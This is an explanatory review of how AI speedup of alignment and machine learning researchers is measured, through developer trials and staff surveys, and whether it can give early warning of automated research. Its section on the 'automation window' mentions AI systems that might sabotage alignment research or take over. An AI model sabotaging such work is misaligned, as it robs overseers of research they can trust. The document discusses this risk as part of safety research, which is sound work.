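# AI speedup of alignment and machine learning researchers as an early sign of automated research

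## What AI uplift to researchers is, and why it might warn of automation

AI uplift to researchers is a researcher's output with AI divided by the same researcher's output without it, so an uplift of 2 means that AI doubles the output. Uplift matters most among researchers who build AI, because a rise there might be an early sign that AI systems are about to do most of that research themselves. AI already does part of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was generating half of the new code at Google by early 2026.

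Capabilities researchers make AI systems more able, for instance by finding ways to train a better model with the same computing power. Alignment researchers try to ensure that the systems do what their developers intend, and to detect and contain them when they don't. Both are machine learning researchers and share many tools, but a single uplift figure may not fit both groups. It may also be unclear whom a figure covers, because sources define AI research and development ("AI R&D") differently. Chan and colleagues include safety and security work, while *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, includes only work that improves capabilities.

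### Assisting a researcher and replacing one

Research projects in alignment and machine learning go through roughly the same stages: idea, design, code, experiment, analysis and write-up. Suppose an alignment researcher wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. She has to decide what counts as a lie and which cases to compare before she writes the code and runs the experiment. A coding agent can do much of the programming, but no program will check whether her test cases contain lies rather than honest mistakes. A capabilities researcher testing a change to the training process goes through the same stages but usually ends with a number, such as a lower error for the same computing power, that largely settles whether the change helped.

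Toner and colleagues divide the work similarly. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most valuable for the engineers' tasks.

AI assists a researcher when a person still chooses the question and judges the answer, even if that person writes none of the code. It replaces the researcher when a project goes from question to finding without a person doing either. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws much the same distinction between what AI already does, such as labelling data, monitoring other models and helping with coding, and a fully automated pipeline, which would also generate and criticise ideas, pick informative experiments and interpret the results. In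 practice the boundary is blurred, and Toner and colleagues decline to draw it for anything short of full automation because, they say, real workflows mix human and machine contributions in complicated ways.

Uplift measures how much AI assists a researcher. It is the ratio of a researcher's productivity with AI to the same researcher's productivity without it, so it no longer applies once no human is doing the research. Using uplift to predict when AI will replace researchers therefore means inferring replacement from a measure of assistance.

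### Uplift to a task, a person and a laboratory

The narrowest measure is task speedup, the change in the time someone needs to finish a given task when AI is allowed. A large task speedup can shorten a person's total working time by much less. If a researcher spends a third of her time coding and AI lets her code three times as fast, coding shrinks from 1/3 of her old working time to 1/9. The other 2/3 is unchanged, so the same work now takes 2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9 of the time. This saves her about 22% of her working time, an uplift of 9/7, or about 1.29.

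She will probably use the time saved to do more work, though, and the extra work will lean towards tasks that AI has sped up. This is why METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes three measures in a note on task substitution. Uplift on old tasks compares how long the work she did before AI takes with and without it, which gives the 1.29. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work she chooses to do once she has AI. If she divides her hours as before, she now produces three times as much code and the same amount of everything else, which would have taken 2/3 + (3 × 1/3) = 1.67 times as long without AI.

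The third measure is value uplift, the change in the total value of what she produces. Under METR's assumptions, it lies between the other two, and where it falls depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of ideas and analysis. The Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, raises each input to the power of its share of her time and multiplies the results, which here gives 3^(1/3), or about 1.44. So the same researcher could truthfully report a gain of 3, 1.67, 1.44 or 1.29, depending on what she was asked.

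The ordering holds if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps them with each task, but they may not do either. METR calls work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick and easy a "Cadillac task", and someone who spends a week on such tasks can have a very large speedup but gain little value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools that same month, it therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

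Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output, including coding and all other work. METR's Thomas Kwa distinguishes serial from parallel uplift (Kwa (2026)). A serial uplift of 5 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything five times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 5 means it is as useful as having five times as many researchers. The two aren't interchangeable, because five people can't always divide up work in which each step depends on the last.

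A laboratory's overall progress speedup is the factor by which its models improve faster than before. It depends on researchers' labour and on computing power, which is used both for experiments and for training the models. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra points out that if AI caused this, it must have sped up each researcher by much more than a factor of two, because labour is only one of the inputs.

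### The automation window

Alignment researchers have their own reason to care when automation arrives. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, when systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The automation window applies this idea to research. It is the period when AI can do much useful alignment research and is not yet too dangerous to rely on for it.

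Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be no such period, because systems good enough to help might already be good enough to take over. It might also be too brief for anyone to get much out of it. Even if it lasts, people might fail to get useful work from the systems, either because they cannot tell good alignment research from bad or because the systems sabotage it. He also worries that the abilities needed for safety work will come much later than those needed to automate capabilities research, which would leave little time to use them. Better precautions would extend this period, and AI could also help to build them.

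What people should work on now depends partly on when AI will speed up alignment research and how long that period will last. If AI lets alignment researchers work ten times as fast in two years, a project that takes a year today would then take about five weeks, so doing it this year would save only five weeks of the later period. That is a reason to put off a lot of present work, but its strength depends on the length of the period, because the amount of work done is speed multiplied by time. At ten times today's pace, six months would yield five years' worth of present work, while two weeks would yield twenty weeks' worth. If the period is going to be short, or never comes, most of the work that gets done will be what people do beforehand.

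*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts two simple models of how human and AI labour combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, to which humans and AI each contribute, so the human part is marginal if the AI part is going to be far larger. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so the understanding they build today multiplies what they get from AI later. A commenter replied that supervisory skill won't be the bottleneck for long, and that people should first work on methods for overseeing stronger models, which would benefit everybody's research. The commenter would also put present effort into problems that AI will do little to accelerate, such as very conceptual questions and policy, and into problems that a few years of human work could make manageable for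 AI.

Within a single project, the additive picture is plausible for running a standard set of tests, and the multiplicative picture for deciding what a test of deception should measure. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Demitri Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified execution within six to twelve months, with open-ended technical work to follow. He did not expect AI to replace, within eighteen months, the judgement needed to turn a vague concern into a precise question or to choose which directions matter. He therefore advised against hiring or funding people mainly to implement things. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that using AI for safety work is a priority now rather than something to prepare for. Such advice depends on the accuracy of the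 forecast behind it, so a measurement that showed which stage of research AI was about to take over would be useful.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before an event to leave time to act. A coincident indicator changes along with the event, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards and confirms it. How early a leading indicator must change depends on who has to respond. Three months' notice may be enough to move staff to another project, but it is unlikely to be enough to pass a law.

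Chan and colleagues classify capability evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. They add that these tests can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. The number of researchers a company employs looks more like a lagging indicator. It may hold steady or even grow until very late, because researchers become more valuable as long as some step of the work still needs them.

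One measure from such tests is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating human time to a model's chance of success. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes. A year later Africa was using an estimate of 14.5 hours, which he thought might be too high. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, and a long horizon does not imply reliability. In the original study, horizons were about five times shorter at an 80% success rate.

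A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score so that models from different dates can be compared. Any single benchmark soon stops being useful for this because models score close to full marks on it. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal version, which supplied the published measurement behind the twofold figure. The slope of the index over time measures the pace of progress.

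A model can score well on time horizons and indices, which measure what it can do, without providing much uplift to the people who work with it. For example, a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time may add little to a team's output if the team needs nine hours to check each result.

### The inference in four premises

What would make uplift a leading indicator of automated alignment research? The works above use the argument in pieces. The following is a reconstruction of the whole, and it needs four premises:

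1. The measurements track real gains.
2. Gains on tasks pass through to research progress.
3. Gains in general machine learning work carry over to alignment work.
4. Uplift rises gradually enough before full automation to give warning.

Randomised trials, staff surveys and company logs provide evidence on whether the measurements reflect real gains. One reason for doubt is a METR trial from early 2025 in which, as Kwa recalls, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

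Whether speeding up individual tasks speeds up research depends on the stages that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding can only double the project's speed. Evidence comes from records of how researchers spend their time, economic models that relate code to research output, and how quickly capabilities indices rise at whole laboratories.

The evidence on whether uplift in general machine learning extends to alignment consists of comparisons between safety teams and other teams, and experiments in which AI agents and human researchers attempt the same alignment problems. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety is harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, and they note that data comparing the teams' gains are scarce. If uplift does not extend to alignment, a high uplift figure would still be a warning, which is not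 true of the other premises. It would mean that capabilities research was advancing faster than alignment research, and that the window might close before alignment research had made much use of it.

Testing the premise that change will be gradual requires dated series of measurements, long enough to compare earlier readings with what AI systems could later do unaided. A steady climb would give people time to react. Africa thinks sudden jumps are possible, for example if someone finds an easy way to check alignment claims and work that had depended on human judgement quickly becomes automatable. The experts Toner and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. They also held different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not resolve the disagreement. The workshop report therefore warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard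 to detect in advance or to rule out.

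## Time saved on a task: randomised trials of developers

The first premise is that the measurements track real gains. Comparing how long tasks take with and without AI can give the wrong speedup, because people choose when to use AI. If a developer gives AI her tedious, well-defined tasks and keeps the hard ones, the AI tasks will take less time even if AI contributes nothing. If she turns to AI only when she is stuck, a useful tool will seem to slow her down.

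In a randomised trial, the developer doesn't choose when to use AI. She lists her tasks, and a coin flip decides for each one whether she may use it. Over enough tasks, the two groups will be about equally hard and equally familiar, so if their average times differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is AI. Randomising by task rather than by person also allows each developer's times with AI to be compared with her own times without it, so it matters less that some people work faster than others. But her list may still not be representative of her work, and abandoning tasks after seeing the result of the coin flip can still bias the comparison.

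Trials from 2023 and 2024 generally found gains. In one described in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it. A trial at Google found a 21% speedup. Field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found a 26% gain in output, measured by counts such as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), though according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) the gain was concentrated among junior developers. The web server was an artificial exercise, and output counts can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces. The evidence is also still thin, as *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers only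 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised trials, and their designs vary widely.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) combined real work with a fixed measure of success. The participants were 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes.

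Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The study then assigned each task by simulated coin flip, with AI allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time. Developers recorded their screens, reported their own working times, including any revisions after review, and earned $150 an hour with or without AI.

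The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the time T that each task took:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here AI is 1 if AI was allowed on the task after the coin flip and 0 if it was not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The forecast stands in for difficulty, and including it removes much of the noise caused by differences in task size. Developers made the forecast before the coin flip, so the result could not affect it. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

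After adjustment for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the raw averages they took 34% longer, partly because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group (these were forecast to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the other group). The 19% measures the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it, since developers prompted no AI model on about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks in the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled.

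The developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed that it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts who made predictions were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI.

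The developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the measured ratio was 1.19, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). Someone with the same bias who reported working twice as fast would really be working about 1.3 times as fast. But there is no good reason to think the factor is the same for other people or later tools, and the trial's wide confidence interval makes it imprecise even for these sixteen developers. Knowing about the error may also change what people report. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they had such findings in mind.

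### What slowed the developers down

One of the sixteen developers was the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser. He worked on nine tasks with AI and ten without, in code he knew well. He was most surprised that the agent failed to match the style of the existing code. When he asked it for a large number of tests, it ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, so he kept correcting it and refining his instructions. The job took more than four hours, and he had expected it to take one. He thought that making a game of getting the agent to do all the repetitive work was more fun than typing it out, but probably no faster.

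Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for why AI slowed developers down and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. With AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task that a developer already knew well.

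Inexperience with the tools does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had tried Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. This is compatible with a skill that takes a long time to learn, but one person is weak evidence.

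Some of the extra time may also have gone into extra work. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast for the task, though this difference could easily be due to chance, and the code may just have been wordier. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation. Some developers also found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have benefited in ways other than saving time.

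Faulty timekeeping is unlikely to explain the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. The researchers also found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

The result therefore looks sound for these developers on these tasks with these tools. It is much weaker evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save a lot of time. The trial may also have missed some tasks on which AI would have helped more. Another participant later recalled withholding important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and leaving out large, open-ended ones because they seemed a poor fit for the study.

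### The follow-up and its missing tasks

A second trial began in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published its results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned against relying on them. The trial had data from 57 developers, 143 repositories (stores of a project's code) and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

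| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero effect. The evidence for a change between the trials is a little clearer. If the first trial's estimate and the follow-up's estimate for returning developers are treated as independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough, and it compares the ten returning developers with all sixteen from the first trial.

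The estimated benefit from AI was lower for the new developers. This is surprising because their projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where the first trial's explanations would predict a larger benefit. The difference could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap. It could also reflect who agreed to take part and which tasks they brought.

A growing share of developers told METR that they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from it. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% were holding back some of their tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty by hand. The trial therefore left out tasks like this, on which AI would save 90% of the time. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to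 accept the restriction. METR thought that developers' expectations of AI were the main reason people and tasks were missing, and that lower pay probably contributed.

After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse than an unrepresentative task list because it undermines the comparison between working with and without AI. If developers tend to abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining tasks will make working without AI look faster than it is, and AI will look less useful than it is.

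Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for forty, then returns to the result. She could reasonably report five minutes or forty-five. The developers also said the quality of their work sometimes differed with AI, for example in the number of tests they wrote, so the two groups of tasks didn't always end with the same product.

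METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. It thought AI was likely speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone do not support this claim, which depends on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias.

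### How withheld tasks hide a gain

An example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI shortens 60 of them by 5% and the other 40 by 60%. She saves 3 hours on the first group and 24 on the second, a true saving of 27%.

Now suppose that she can't face doing the second kind of task by hand and withholds half of them. The trial receives 60 tasks with a small saving and 20 with a large one. They would take 80 hours without AI, and AI saves 3 + 12 = 15 of those hours, so the trial finds a saving of about 19%. It has flipped its coins fairly and measured every time correctly, and 19% is the right answer for the tasks it received. More tasks chosen in the same way would only make the wrong answer more precise. (METR's regression averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours, so it would give 33% and 23%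 for the same tasks, but the true gain would still be larger than the measured one.)

Withholding tasks can make the measured saving fall while the true saving rises, which is worse for an early warning than an underestimate. Suppose that AI improves until it saves 80% on those 40 tasks, and the developer responds by withholding three quarters of them. Her true saving rises from 27% to 35%. The trial now has 60 tasks with a small saving and 10 with a large one, so the measured saving falls to 11 hours out of 70, or about 16%. A series of such trials could make progress seem to level off just when it was accelerating, unless the researchers also tracked how many tasks people withheld.

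TFD (2026), who was not part of the METR team, used the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to examine how much the effect varied within the sample. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% over all the tasks. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for a single developer was 25%. Developers therefore do seem to have gained more on the tasks where they expected to gain most, which is a premise of the selection argument. However, TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference.

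TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose high values and didn't present this as a best guess. The estimate may still be too low, because it extrapolates from tasks that people were willing to do by hand. None of the averages in the analysis is close to the 90% saving on the twenty-hour task that one developer described avoiding.

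Developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they like it or believe in it, but weaker evidence that it saves them time. Most of the first trial's developers chose to keep using a tool that had slowed them down. Those who refuse to work without AI may well be gaining a lot from it, but their refusal isn't a measurement of that gain.

### From open-source developers to machine learning researchers

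An alignment researcher who wants a probe that detects lying might write a few hundred lines of new code, run them for a week and never use them again. She doesn't have to fit her code into a million-line codebase or satisfy a reviewer who enforces its style. Most of the conditions that Becker and colleagues linked to the slowdown are absent, so AI would probably have sped up her coding even in early 2025. An engineer who maintains a laboratory's main training code is much more like the sixteen developers, because she works on a large, complicated system that she knows well and that depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The slowdown is better evidence about her work than about the researcher's, at least with the tools of early 2025.

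It is also harder to tell when a research task is finished. In METR's first trial, other developers usually reviewed the changes, so careless work would often have taken extra time to fix later. Experimental code can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, and perhaps nobody will check. A researcher could then record a large task speedup and a worthless result. Some evidence suggests that agents make such mistakes harder to notice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) recruited 59 computer science students, 11 of them doctoral students, and compared coding agents with chatbots. Those with agents were more productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend afterwards. Research code often needs to change after every result, so researchers may lose some of the time they saved on the first version when they revise it.

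Direct evidence about researchers is scarce, so *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) relies on the Copilot experiment and a study of customer-support workers when it discusses the likely speedup from AI-assisted research. It notes that neither study measures research.

After the follow-up, METR listed several ways to change its method. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI and require more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same task, or use surveys, records of AI use and tests of what agents can do alone. It had already started analysing such records, and that same month it published an analysis of 5,305 Claude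 Code transcripts from its own technical staff, which aimed to put an upper bound on their gains from AI.

METR has since piloted the fixed-task design on machine learning work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

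This design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't withhold tasks, and nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse. The pilot counts only active human time, so an agent's running time doesn't inflate the total. However, the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. To get the uplift over working without AI, it would have to be multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. Fable 5 would make people about 2.7 times as fast as they are without AI if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

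The comparison between models may be more useful as an early warning. METR could repeat it with each new release, and rising results would show that the tools were improving even after researchers had stopped working without them. But they would show this only for a task with a clear score, which is much closer to the capabilities researcher's training experiment than to deciding what counts as a lie.

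A faster result on a set task doesn't guarantee that people get more done in their own work, either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) makes this objection to studies with assigned tasks, and found that better scores did not bring more completed work. That is compatible with the METR pilot, since speeding up a script is only a small part of most people's work.

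## What researchers say they gain: surveys and their errors

Surveys avoid two problems that spoiled METR's follow-up trial. Nobody has to give up AI, and answers can cover a person's whole job instead of a list of tasks. But respondents have to estimate how much they would have got done over the same period without AI, which they haven't observed. They may also interpret "productivity" differently from the survey's designers.

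### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them in depth. On average, survey respondents said that they used Claude, the company's own model, in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. Both sets of answers came from the same survey, so the reported increase depends on how well they remembered 2024. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

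Anthropic also asked people how Claude affected their time and output on each kind of coding task. On average, they reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more for almost every kind. But some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Most of them attributed this to debugging and cleaning up its code, or to understanding code they hadn't written. Others had used Claude to test more thoroughly, or to persist with problems they would once have abandoned. The 50% figure therefore seems to refer mainly to output, whereas the randomised trials measured time.

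Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was work that nobody would have done otherwise, and mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, small repairs and exploratory experiments. As a rough illustration, suppose someone produces 1.5 times as much as before, uses Claude for 59% of it, and would not otherwise have done 27% of that part. The new work then equals 1.5 × 0.59 × 0.27 = 0.24 of her former output, or nearly half of the 50% gain. If the new work is worth a third as much as the rest, the value of her output has risen by about 34%. This is only an illustration because Anthropic didn't ask for shares of output. Some new work may also be worth more than the old. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem.

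The survey offered less evidence that Claude was replacing anyone. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and the smallest reported gains were in design and planning. In interviews, people said they kept strategic decisions and questions of taste for themselves, though many expected that boundary to keep moving.

Anthropic has also polled staff about particular models and published the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated gains of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. The sample is so small that leaving out the highest estimate lowers the mean to about 115%. An earlier card reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for a group of heavy users. The lower mean for Opus 4.6 probably reflects who answered more than any difference between the models.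 METR (2026) raised similar objections when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic asked technical staff how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". According to METR, this was a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary mean is 5x.

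This poll is more informative than the earlier ones because its sample is larger, but it is hard to know what respondents meant by "productivity". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one straightforward reading of the 4x figure, in which Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour. Most people answering a poll on Slack probably did not have that comparison in mind. The difference between 2.5x and 4x also does not show how much better the newer model was, because the two polls used different kinds of average and had very different numbers of respondents.

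In a separate survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around the model. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It also followed up early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

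### How one week gives two answers

Suppose an alignment researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, she would spend all of them on core work, such as designing and running tests of a probe that detects lying. With AI, she spends 30 hours on core work, which goes 1.25 times as fast, and 10 hours on extras such as interactive charts, which go 10 times as fast. An hour of extras done by hand is worth only 15% as much as an hour of core work done by hand.

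| Work | Hours spent with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI | Value, in hours of core work done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 30 | 30 × 1.25 = 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Extras | 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 × 0.15 = 15 |
| Whole week | 40 | 137.5 | 52.5 |

The researcher can truthfully say that this week's work would have taken 137.5 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.4x, but her week has become only 1.3x as valuable (52.5/40).

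Ten hours she spends on the extras with AI are worth 15 hours of unassisted core work, while ten more hours of AI-assisted core work would be worth only 12.5. AI has made the extras so quick that some are now worth doing. Shifting time to these quicker tasks raises the speed figure much more than the value figure.

The speed gain can also rise while the value gain stays the same. Suppose better tools make her 30 times as fast at a new set of extras, each worth only 5% as much as core work. Her ten hours on extras now produce what would have taken 300 hours by hand, so her speed gain rises to 8.4x. The extras are still worth 15 hours of core work, so her value gain is still 1.3x. Anyone tracking the speed gain for signs of automation would see it more than double in a year, even though AI had added no further value to her research.

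Value is closer to what matters but harder to estimate. If the extras are worth 50% as much as core work instead of 15%, the value gain for the original week is 2.2x. The lower weight may be about right for charts. For an extra check on whether the probe works with a different model, the researcher might not know the right weight until months later, when she learns whether the check exposed a mistake. She can at least compare the time a task took with the time similar tasks used to take.

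METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI. If so, the 4x figure for Mythos Preview is like the 3.4x in the example, and the gain in value could be far smaller.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR ran a survey designed to separate the two quantities. It analysed answers from 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI agents for coding for only seven months.

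One question was about speed. Three were about value:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If the team had to replace the respondent with "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" who had no AI, how many would it have to hire?
- What fraction of the value of the respondent's work would remain without AI?

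The median speed gain was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher because of substitution, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It had thought many people would be spending time on things like small websites, which might take 30 times as long to build by hand and add little value.

The differences among answers to the value questions are a useful measure of error. METR intended the first and third questions to be equivalent, since someone who would have needed two months to produce last month's work would have produced half its value in one, but the answers did not match. METR also expected the number of replacements to be higher than the number of months, because splitting a job between people is less efficient, but the answers didn't clearly show this. So the choice between reasonable wordings can change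 the result by about as much as a year of progress might. Anyone comparing surveys over time would have to keep the question the same.

In one such question, METR asked people to estimate their gain at three dates. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents thought their gain had grown by about 54% in a year and expected it to grow another 25% in the next. That would be a slowdown, although people may just be cautious when they forecast. As in Anthropic's survey, respondents estimated the past figure from memory.

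METR notes that the 1.3x estimate for March 2025 is close to the speedup that developers in its first trial believed they had at around that time. The agreement suggests that people reported their beliefs consistently, but it doesn't show that those beliefs were accurate, because the developers in the trial were actually slower with AI.

Reported gains in value were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, worked at startups, or used Claude Code or Codex. Experience may make AI more useful, or people who find it useful may use it more. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the errors found in METR's trial, or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to shift towards tasks where AI helps a lot. METR weakly favours the view that its staff's estimates were more accurate, but the survey can't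 show whether this is true.

METR looked more closely at the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. None of the seven therefore provided good evidence of a tenfold gain in value. The headline figures are medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, but such errors would matter a great deal in a poll of 16 people that reported a mean.

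### What people would give up to keep AI

Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI tools, since someone whose work is worth twice as much with them should be reluctant to lose them. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month.

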